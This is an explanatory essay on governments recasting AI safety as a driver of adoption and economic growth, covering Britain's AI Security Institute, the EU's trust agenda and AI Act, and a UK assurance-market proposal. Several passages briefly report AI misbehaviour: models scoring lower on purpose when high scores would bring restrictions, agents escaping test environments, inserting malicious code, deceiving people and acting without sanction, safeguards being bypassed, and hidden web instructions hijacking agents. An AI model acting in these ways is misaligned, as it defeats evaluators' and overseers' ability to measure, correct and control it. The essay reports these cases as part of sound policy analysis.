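# Presenting AI safety as a condition for adoption and growth

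## The argument that safety makes AI adoption possible

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. Researchers test what a system can do, try to make it behave as intended, and look for ways to limit the damage when it does not. When governments took up the subject seriously in 2023, the main argument for it was preventing disaster. Since about 2024, many people who work on severe risks have added a commercial argument or switched to one. They tell ministers and executives that businesses and the public will not use AI they do not trust, so testing and security make AI profitable. "Reframing" is a short name for this shift to presenting safety work as a condition for adoption and economic growth. Safety advocates disagree about whether it kept the worst dangers on government agendas or gave governments a polite way to drop them.

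### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or comparable harm, through misuse or loss of human control. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following in that incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

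Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an advanced AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe what it would require in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others think systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch them first. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a loss of control.

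*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen occasions, across ten test runs, on which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These incidents are far less serious than an AI that nobody can switch off, but they are the relevant kind of misbehaviour.

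An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, and developers or governments often run one before release. UK government testers look at cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The method has a growing weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now often recognise when they are being tested, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would bring restrictions.

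AI assurance is a broad field of services, such as testing, auditing and certification, that show whether an AI system works as claimed. An audit compares a system or an organisation with an existing standard. An evaluation for dangerous capabilities is more exploratory, because testers are looking for things the model can do that its developer never advertised. Much of the argument about presenting safety as a condition for adoption depends on how much these two activities overlap.

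Some governments run institutes that do such testing themselves. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute, a research organisation in the science and technology department, says it tests leading systems before and after release, shares the results with policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researches remedies, partly through more than £15 million in grants to outside teams.

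### How the disaster case lost ground

In late 2024, a politician could still argue for AI safety by warning of disaster. That November, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, addressed the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. She mentioned experts who fear human extinction and warned against letting ambition carry people "into our own undoing" (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*). Seven months later, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The main concerns in it are strain on power grids and the risk of missing out. In 2023, the G7 had asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test for biological threats and for models that copy themselves.

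Kraus attributes the change largely to the return of Donald Trump, whose administration thinks AI rules slow American companies in a race with China. Some Republicans had also come to hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, which made the phrase a liability. In January 2025 a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made the race feel closer.

But the turn had begun before Trump's election. In 2022 France proposed that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Then ChatGPT appeared, and a French start-up, Mistral, raised €105 million. By late 2023 France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for these models. One of Mistral's co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of compliance "could kill Mistral". In Britain, too, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned an AI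 Opportunities Action Plan in July 2024, four months before the American vote. The UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) records that Kyle introduced the plan the following January with the government's promise of a faster-growing economy and good jobs.

By then ministers saw AI mainly as a source of growth, and the argument that it could cause a disaster gave them a reason to be cautious with it. According to the newspaper Eastern Eye, critics were already saying in 2023 that Britain's institute might slow innovation. Acting on the argument also meant working to prevent something that had not happened, whereas AI was already producing revenue, with OpenAI taking in more than $10 billion a year by mid-2025.

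The retreat was never complete. Kraus lists new state laws in California, Texas and Utah, and joint testing among the safety institutes, as exceptions. Much of the evidence for the retreat also comes from communiqués and speeches, which are a better guide to the mood than to what officials kept doing.

### The three links

Advocates of safety work now needed an argument that a growth-minded minister could use, and Raimondo had already supplied one in the same speech. Testing would not stifle innovation, she said: "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation." From the podium, TIME reported, she called this a "virtuous cycle". Spelled out for people whose concern is catastrophe, the argument has three links:

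1. Distrust holds back adoption.
2. Safety work raises trust.
3. The work that raises trust also lowers catastrophic risk.

Raimondo stated the claims about trust but assumed the one about catastrophe. A government that wants only growth doesn't need the claim about catastrophe, but it is essential to anyone who makes the argument to prevent a disaster.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that lasting innovation in emerging economies depends on safety and security. Their example is M-PESA, a Kenyan financial service. Institutional backing and strong security reassured users, and so many people adopted the service that it transformed the national economy. This is a persuasive example of security producing trust. It applies less well to catastrophic risk, because M-PESA's users had their own money at stake and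 so had a strong reason to care about security. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in the communities they write about, which leaves less distrust for safety work to remove.

Proponents have another economic argument, which is that preventing failures saves money. A ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in 2022 cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. Preventing the next such attack would be worth paying for even if it didn't change anyone's trust in AI.

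The weakest step in the argument is the one from trust to catastrophic risk. Suppose a retailer's customer-service chatbot, which runs on a large developer's general-purpose model, keeps getting the refund policy wrong, and customers stop using it. The retailer hires an auditor, who asks the chatbot several hundred questions about refunds and checks the answers against the written policy. The retailer fixes the errors and displays a certificate, and the customers come back. Distrust did hold back adoption, and the audit did raise trust. But nobody has learned whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon, because the auditor had no reason to test for that.

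Real rules often have the same gap. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product that uses it, yet no single product reveals them. They mapped AI governance in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU. Where duties exist, they mostly fall on the people who deploy or buy AI, like the retailer. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample requires a model's developer to evaluate it. Anton Leicht, a critic they discuss, thinks governing deployment is what such countries can realistically do.

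In other cases the same work serves both purposes. A company that uses an AI agent to process invoices and a government worried about cyberattacks both want to know that hidden instructions on a web page cannot hijack the agent. As businesses hand more tasks to agents, they gain a direct interest in whether those agents stay within their permissions and stop on command. How much a commercial test helps reduce catastrophic risk therefore depends on the product and on what the testers look for.

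Work on catastrophic risk can also fail to produce trust. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle disclosed that attackers could get round the safeguards of every model AISI had tested. He also said that Britain would share results from its wider testing of models with allies but could not discuss them publicly. A buyer who hears that the safeguards can be bypassed has grounds to trust AI less, and secret results cannot reassure anyone who is not allowed to see them.

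### Three strengths of the claim

The mildest claim made by people who connect safety with growth is that the two are compatible. When Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he said that the state could protect its communities while the AI industry "continues to thrive" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). The law fits this claim because its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Anyone defending the claim has to show that the rules cost little, but needs no premise about trust. However, the claim gives a government no economic reason to do safety work, so the reason still has to come from the danger.

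Raimondo went further and claimed that safety speeds growth. The UK government made the same claim in a press release about AISI's new name, promising that the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that the effort to understand AI's capabilities would "build trust, enable adoption". This effect can be measured, since uptake should be higher where credible testing exists than where it does not. The argument has a drawback for anyone worried about catastrophe, because a government that funds safety work to increase uptake has little reason to pay for tests that customers never notice.

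Kyle made the boldest claim, that growth is impossible without safety. After listing new jobs, higher productivity and a smaller state, he told the Munich audience that "none of that is possible" without mitigating AI's risks, because businesses will use only what they can trust. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* similarly warns that without safety "the acceleration everyone wants will stall". It compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry without which companies could not do business online at scale.

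The claim that safety makes AI adoption possible is hard to believe as a description of the present. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. People adopted AI this widely while, according to Bengio and colleagues, technical safeguards still had significant limitations. The claim is easier to defend as a prediction that one bad enough accident could turn the public against the technology and stop its spread. Today's adoption figures can neither support nor refute that prediction.

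### The five signs

A government's vocabulary is a poor guide to whether catastrophic risk is still on its agenda. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) acknowledged that the change might be only in name, but treated it as a sign of a possibly dangerous narrowing of scope. "Safety" covers harm in general, including harm from faulty machines, while "security" usually implies an attacker. Loss of control needs no attacker, so a security institute might be expected to drop it. Yet when Kyle announced the change, he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, so that risk remained on the agenda, at least in the announcement.

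An agenda can also retain the word "safety" without its substance. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of those provisions are in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least.

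Five signs make a better test: the written mandate, money and staff, access to models, legal powers, and what leaders say and do. These signs can support different conclusions, as Britain's institute illustrates. Its published research areas include keeping control of systems that do not behave as intended, and models that copy themselves, so its mandate covers catastrophic risk. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Companies let it test leading models before release.

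The institute's legal powers, however, are limited. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that it cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. Its access depends on the companies' cooperation, and if one refuses, nobody has a duty to tell Parliament or the public. Such limits are usual. Raimondo assured her audience that the American institute was "not a regulator", and Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on what they find.

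Leaders' statements about a government's priorities are easy to observe but also easy to misread. In the Munich speech, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers", said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and promised that government testing was no barrier to market access. Listeners could have drawn very different conclusions about Britain's priorities. A minister's response to a bad test result just before a product launch would be better evidence, but Britain's institute cannot block a release, so the company decides whether to go ahead.

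## The European Union's case for trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2026

Six years before Raimondo did, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, was arguing that trust speeds adoption. In April 2018, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, it published an AI strategy that combined more investment, preparation for social change, and an ethical and legal framework. That June it appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. The Commission had a commercial motive, because European AI companies lagged behind American and Chinese ones but might still compete on trust.

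### Ethics as a competitive advantage

In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the group called trust "a prerequisite" for developing and using AI. It warned that if AI did not demonstrably deserve trust, citizens might not adopt it and Europe would lose much of the economic benefit. It said an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake", and that Europe could build "a unique brand of AI" on it. The group gave no evidence that distrust deters users, although surveys can test this.

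The Commission presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. Vice-President Andrus Ansip called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" that could give Europe a competitive advantage, according to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the Commission's summary page, describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements for it: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. A voluntary checklist turned these requirements into questions for developers.

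The guidelines gave "technical robustness and safety" an ordinary engineering meaning that covered accurate and reproducible results, resistance to attack, and a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. The phrase could also have covered catastrophic risk.

### Metzinger's charge

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes at length. He wrote that "trustworthy AI" was "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy, and argued that reliable AI would make an unethical company more effective at behaving unethically. He thought the story about trust was about "developing future markets", with ethics debates as decoration for an investment strategy.

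The complaint about the word "trustworthy" is the weaker of the two criticisms, since the final text, as Smuha notes, applies the term to the people and processes around a system as well as to the machine. The remark about unethical companies is more serious because a product can deserve its customer's trust and still endanger everyone else. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a poisoner as well as to an honest chemist.

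Metzinger's evidence came from the drafting. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the two held workshops and proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed to remove the phrase "red lines" from the whole document. Both it and the word "non-negotiable" were removed, and the final version used "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, or 26 counting their lobbyists, while only four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had ensured the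 deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta.

In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the practice "ethics-washing" and defined it as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He still considered the guidelines better than anything China or the United States had. He did not object to using ethics as a selling point, only to doing so with too little behind it. Two years later he told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right, and that technology people could trust might be Europe's unique selling point.

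Other participants defended both the text and the process. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the result a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced it. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, points out that its rules called for consensus, so no faction could impose its views. She also notes that any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, including Metzinger. She adds that the text still sets limits, since it treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". Her point about consensus only partly answers Metzinger's complaint that words were taken out, because a consensus rule stops a faction from forcing words into a document but also gives it leverage to get others removed.

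### The passage on long-term concerns

The draft of December 2018 had a short section headed "Potential longer-term concerns", which named artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI means a system that could learn any intellectual task a human can. A footnote explained that each generation of a self-improving AGI would build a more powerful one, and that at some point the system "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The experts conceded that the probability might be very low, but argued that the harm could be very high, so Europe should spend money on reducing its ignorance.

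The final guidelines dropped the section and kept only a footnote, quoted by Klöver and Fanta, which said that some members counted strong AI and superintelligence among long-term risks and many others considered this unrealistic. The mathematician Olle Häggström had helped Metzinger with text for the guidelines, but none of it appeared in the final version. Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his verdict that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

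Klöver and Fanta report that the members who threatened to withdraw over the passage were two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, rather than industry representatives. Smuha confirms that members from industry, academia and civil society often did not divide by sector over AGI. The group argued about AGI until the last hour of its last meeting. Almost everyone accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether AGI was one. The more than 500 people who commented on the draft split in the same way.

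The draft argued that even a small chance of enormous harm from AGI justified research, without claiming that AGI was likely. Sceptics had reason to call the scenario unrealistic in 2019, when every AI system in use did one narrow kind of task, but that objection does not rebut the draft's argument. The emphasis on trust probably made the passage easier to drop, since no customer had asked about such a danger.

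### From guidelines to law

The Commission's White Paper of 19 February 2020 moved the argument from voluntary ethics to binding rules. It proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", built with investment and skills, and an "ecosystem of trust", built with law. The Commission argued that lack of trust was one of the main things holding back the uptake of AI, and that clear rules for high-risk uses would give citizens the confidence to use it and companies the legal certainty to sell it. Two ethicists from the Expert Group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

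The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has the same rationale. One of its purposes, under Article 1, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the preamble, common rules are needed "to foster the development, use and uptake of AI". Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems that ordinary people might encounter and have reason to distrust, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or mark exams.

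The Act is also the best evidence against the charge of ethics-washing, because the ethical debate did not replace regulation, though it may have delayed it by up to five years. Smuha had already noted that in June 2019, after publishing its guidelines, the Expert Group called for exploring binding rules on traceability, auditing and oversight before release. Three of the four proposed red lines later appeared in the Act in some form. It bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. The fourth, on autonomous weapons, was left out because the Act does not apply to military systems.

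### The argument turned round

In 2019, critics objected that Europe could not lead in ethical AI without first leading in AI. Floridi replied in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* that "innovate first, fix later" was a costly mistake and could set off a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. He called ethics "an innovation enabler that offers a competitive advantage".

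By 2025 the critics were winning. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had published a report on competitiveness that listed heavy regulation among the reasons Europe lagged in technology. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) highlights the phrases "simplification", "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" in the language surrounding the proposal. The Commission had earlier argued that companies would hold back from AI without rules, but it was now trying to keep the rules from discouraging them.

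The trust argument can be turned against regulation because both sides want greater uptake of AI. If a government regulates to increase uptake, evidence that regulation reduces it is a reason to stop. A government that regulates to prevent deaths can accept lower uptake as a consequence.

The official reason for the delay was more practical. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines for high-risk systems before the duties took effect. This is reasonable, since companies cannot easily build to unfinished standards. But it does not explain why the Omnibus also lightened some duties for smaller organisations.

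Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, approved the text in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The dates below come from the leasing federation Leaseurope (2026) and from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

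| Duty | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibitions | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus added some restrictions as well as loosening others. It prohibits AI used to make non-consensual intimate deepfakes or images of child sexual abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. On that reading, the high-risk rules have survived, but they will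 not apply before December 2027.

### The duties on the most capable models

The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's rules on catastrophic risk, which are in a different part of the law. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. The preamble gives examples of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last is close to the worry that the Expert Group had cut down to a footnote five years earlier.

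The trust argument does not explain how catastrophic risk returned to the bill. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations and kept them despite opposition from France, Germany and Italy. But the trust argument had put a bill in front of them. If the Commission had not spent four years telling governments that rules would help Europe's AI market, there might have been no bill to which lawmakers could add duties about weapons and loss of control. This is some of the better evidence for the reframing, although the argument helped efforts to address catastrophic risk only by accident.

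The reason the Omnibus left these duties in place is less certain. They had applied since August 2025, and developers already had an official code of practice to follow, so unfinished standards were no excuse for delay. They also fall on only a few companies, most of them American. Postponing the duties would have done little for the European manufacturers and start-ups that the Omnibus was supposed to help.

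The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists its new powers, which are to evaluate a model before release, restrict access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Britain's institute has none of these powers but far more people than the Commission's evaluation unit, which employs 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit this small has to choose which models to examine closely, and must otherwise rely on what developers tell it.

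Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the duties. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office had also briefed the Act's advisory forum on incidents and on the automation of AI research. Many of the Commission's own experts had called dangers of this kind unrealistic in 2019.

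The Commission has also kept making the trust argument. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told a conference in autumn 2026 that innovation-friendly regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. According to the summary of the speech in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), she also pointed to incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. By then, critics within the EU were complaining that the Commission enforced the Act too slowly and with too few staff.

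## A think-tank proposal to grow an AI assurance industry in Britain

The European Commission expected rules to make people trust AI and therefore buy it. In July 2024, a week after Labour won the British general election, two researchers offered the new government a more attractive version of this argument. They said that making AI trustworthy could itself become a large British industry.

The UK Day One Project, which was drafting growth policies for the incoming government, commissioned a briefing from Jam Kraprayoon and Bill Anderson-Samways of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies how to get the benefits of advanced AI while limiting its risks. The project published the briefing, *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), with the Social Market Foundation, another think tank. *Assuring growth* started from the claim that distrust holds back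 adoption. It cited a finding that 93% of Americans had concerns about self-driving cars, and The Economist's view that businesses were slow to adopt AI largely because they worried about data security, biased algorithms and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In the Social Market Foundation's press release, *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*, Kraprayoon summarised the argument: "Assurance leads to trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption leads to innovation."

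All of these worries are about products that crash, leak data or make mistakes. Customers notice such faults and will pay someone to fix them. The two researchers wanted British firms to sell much more than fixes for these faults.

### Alignment research as a product

The proposal defined AI assurance technology as the software, hardware and services that help organisations manage risks from AI, and divided it into alignment, security, auditing, risk management and digital authentication. Much of the list is ordinary business software, such as bias checks, compliance templates and watermarks for AI-generated images, but it also includes a large part of the research agenda of people who worry about catastrophe. Alignment products would include mathematical guarantees of how a system behaves, and AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Auditing tools would include mechanistic interpretability,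 the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Security products would include devices built into chips that could detect someone training a malicious model on stolen hardware.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways presented a catastrophic risk as a commercial one in their entry on "power-aversion", which means designing AI systems that do not seek resources or influence beyond what their task requires. People who fear loss of control care about this because a system that gathers resources may become hard to stop. The entry instead illustrates this behaviour with a financial trading bot that runs phishing campaigns without its manager's knowledge and causes large losses, which a bank would pay to prevent.

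Most of these products had no such obvious customer. The proposal said that industry had historically neglected the alignment techniques on its list, and that demand for some technologies was weak. The best evidence of an existing market was Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that the accounting firm Deloitte had recently bought. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. So a company can earn money by testing for catastrophic risk, but its customers are the few developers that build the most capable models.

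### Creating the customers

The proposal's main answer to weak demand was to legally require companies to prove that their models were safe, which would make them buy the tools to do it. It recommended that the government adopt a three-year path to mandatory standards on risk assessment, safety and security, and compared these with the emissions standards that had driven investment in British climate technology.

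The proposed standards were aimed at catastrophic risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had already published voluntary guidance for developers of the most capable models. It covered evaluations, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protection against theft, and safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted to make parts of this guidance compulsory once they were precise enough to enforce, and only where the risks were significant, as in critical national infrastructure.

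To the objection that AI companies would move elsewhere, the proposal replied that the EU and the United States already had binding rules, that three years' notice would give companies certainty, and that reliable products would sell better. The first argument soon stopped applying to the United States, because Donald Trump revoked the cited American order in January 2025. The argument about sales depends on buyers being able to tell which products are reliable, which a good standard lets them do.

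They also proposed that AISI give £10 million of its existing budget to early-stage projects and that researchers get free use of public computers. Another £50 million would go on "pull mechanisms", such as prizes, which pay only when someone has met a stated goal. One suggestion was a £10 million prize for a way to let an auditor confirm facts about a model, such as that its training data contained nothing sensitive, without seeing the data. Private donors would match part of the public money. The proposal's precedent was a NASA competition for lunar landers that awarded $2 million and prompted $20 million of investment.

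Prizes make sense for a product with no customers yet, because the state in effect becomes the first customer. But someone has to judge when a competitor has won. That is feasible for the auditing problem and much harder for alignment, since models can often detect that they are being tested. The proposal allowed for this difficulty by asking DSIT to study which payments suited which technologies before it spent the £50 million.

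### Where the £18 billion came from

The press release promised "over £18bn a year for the UK economy by 2030". The calculation behind it is short. Juniper Ventures, an investment firm in San Francisco, had modelled the world market for AI assurance technology as growing from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways assumed that Britain would win about 8.5% of it, the same as its share of the world cybersecurity market in 2022:

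$276 billion × 0.085 ≈ $23.5 billion, or about £18 billion.

To grow 172-fold in seven years, the market would have to expand by about 109% a year, more than doubling every year from 2023 to 2030. The result is extremely sensitive to this rate. At 50% a year, which would still be fast, the market would reach about $27 billion in 2030 and the British share would be worth £1.8 billion, a tenth of the headline figure. The 8.5% share is also a guess, based on the assumption that Britain's position in an established industry would carry over to one that barely existed. The proposal did acknowledge that the return was difficult to predict, but added that Britain's share could be significantly higher.

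Other forecasters expect much smaller markets, although they define them more narrowly. Gartner (2026), a research firm, puts spending on securing AI systems at almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts just over $1 billion for AI governance in 2030. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion for off-the-shelf governance software in 2030, or 7% of all AI software spending. That implies total AI software spending of roughly $226 billion, less than Juniper's forecast for assurance alone. Juniper's category includes hardware and services, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to see how the world could spend more on checking AI than on AI software.

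Juniper had a financial interest in its forecast. It invests only in AI assurance and launched its first fund in 2024, according to DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that has committed $2.5 million to its second. Anyone raising such a fund needs investors to believe that the market will be large. Juniper also has a safety motive: *AI safety and entrepreneurship*, a directory for founders, lists it as a backer of companies trying to make AI "safe, secure and beneficial for humanity". Neither motive makes the forecast wrong, but the think tanks that repeated it also wanted more assurance work, so nobody who passed it on had much reason to question it. The briefing credited Juniper in its main text, but its summary mentioned only "new modelling", and the press release called $276 billion the market's expected size without naming a forecaster.

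Juniper's investments are better evidence for the proposal than its forecast. They include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. In MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, a page for people training in AI safety research, Juniper also names Goodfire, an interpretability company, and AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents. Some private investors are therefore already funding work that bears on catastrophic risk in the hope of profit, though the sums are tiny compared with $276 billion.

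### The official numbers

Before the proposal appeared, DSIT had a catalogue of assurance techniques and had published an introduction to the subject that year, so the think tanks cannot take credit for everything that followed.

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published in November 2024, was the first official survey of the market. DSIT counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, with about 12,600 employees. Only 84 specialised in it, compared with 17 in a study the year before. The largest group was AI developers, with 225 firms. Together the 524 firms contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy from others.

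This total is hard to reconcile with Juniper's forecast. £1.01 billion is about $1.3 billion, so if both counts were right, Britain alone would account for most of a world market that Juniper had put at $1.6 billion the year before. The two organisations must have counted different things. Juniper may have started too low, in which case the growth needed to reach $276 billion is less extreme than it looks. Either way, nobody can check one set of figures by applying a British share to the other.

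Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did DSIT's calculations, made a more cautious forecast. Its *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* estimates that the industry's GVA would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, even if many of the obstacles to growth remained. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the 2035 figure at £18.8 billion.

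| Forecast | Start | End | Growth per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper, world market | $1.6bn in 2023 | $276bn in 2030 | 109% | Juniper's own model |
| Frontier Economics, British GVA | £1.01bn in 2024 | £6.53bn in 2035 | 18% | Past growth continues |
| UK government roadmap, British GVA | £1.01bn in 2024 | £18.8bn in 2035 | 30% | Barriers to AI adoption fall |

The government's projection for the industry tripled in ten months, although the roadmap has the same 524 firms and £1.01 billion as the earlier survey. The scenario had changed, and the government now described what could happen "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". It did not show how it calculated the new number, but the reasoning is clear enough. DSIT had called assurance a "derivative product", meaning that firms buy more of it as they use more AI.

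Kraprayoon argued that assurance would cause adoption, whereas in the official forecast adoption causes assurance to grow. Both effects could be real, but because the forecast assumes that adoption will spread, it is not evidence that assurance would spread adoption.

The think tanks' 2024 estimate of £18 billion is for revenue in 2030, whereas the government's 2025 estimate of £18.8 billion is for GVA in 2035. The similarity is a coincidence, and the second figure does not confirm the first. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, British AI companies had revenue of £23.9 billion that year but GVA of only £11.8 billion. At the same ratio, £18 billion of assurance revenue would mean about £9 billion of GVA.

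People regularly confuse the revenue and GVA figures. The Social Market Foundation's headline described revenue as money "for the UK economy". *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, makes the reverse mistake by calling the £1 billion of GVA "revenues".

### What the government left out

Ministers adopted the growth argument readily. They did not adopt the mandatory standards that were supposed to create the demand.

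| Proposal in July 2024 | Closest official measure by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A group of government departments to set priorities | A consortium of professional and standards bodies, convened by DSIT |
| A three-year path to mandatory standards | A voluntary code of ethics for people who work in assurance |
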